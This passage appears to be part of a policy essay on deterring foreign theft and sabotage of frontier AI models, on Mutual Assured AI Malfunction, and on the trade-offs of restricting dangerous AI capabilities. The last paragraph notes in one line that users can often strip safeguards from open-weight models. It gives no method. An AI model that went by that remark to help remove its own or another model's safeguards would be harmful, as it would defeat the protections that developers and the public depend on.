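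The gap Gekker and colleagues want to fill is real, because private companies own the most valuable models and no public commitment specifies what a foreign government would suffer for stealing one. They believe that the United States usually identifies the state behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this publicly. The policy would therefore have to specify how to respond when the accused government denies responsibility. Several of the authors work for a company that sells AI security services, though their stated conflicts of interest mostly concern other recommendations, such as testing and audits.

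Deterring theft would probably be harder than deterring sabotage. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show how little sanctions deter it when it can steal billions. China has more to lose because it trades far more, but it might accept sanctions to get a model that could determine its future. No threat to a foreign government would stop an employee who wants to publish a model because he believes AI should be free.

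A declared policy of punishing attacks also conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain both sides. If the United States promised to punish every attack on its AI projects, China would have more reason to fear using sabotage. Delaney therefore lists a commitment to severe retaliation among the policies for people who would rather the United States raced ahead. The United States could try to punish theft while tolerating some sabotage of dangerous projects, but it would have to explain the difference to its rivals and its voters.

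### Who would hold the power

Denying others access to dangerous AI capabilities leaves those capabilities with the few governments and companies that decide who may use the strongest models, and some of those governments may use the models for repression. Qi warns that broad restrictions could also keep poorer countries from developing and widen their technological disadvantage.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting nuclear weapons has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that the limits were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. An AI model small enough to run on common hardware needs no equally scarce material.

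Supporters of denial can reply that they need to restrict only a few hazardous functions. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, not on publishing models in general. Qi likewise favours limits on clearly defined high-risk uses. Under such limits, a student could still use AI to learn chemistry or start a business.

This reply is stronger for biology than for hacking. Few people need help to make a pathogen more infectious, and a developer can vet those who say they do. But millions of programmers need to find flaws in software so they can be fixed, and the same ability helps attackers. Restricting it leaves a small company less protected than a large bank with early access. Narrow limits are also easiest to maintain in a closed model. Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer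 is mostly left to choose whether to release it at all.
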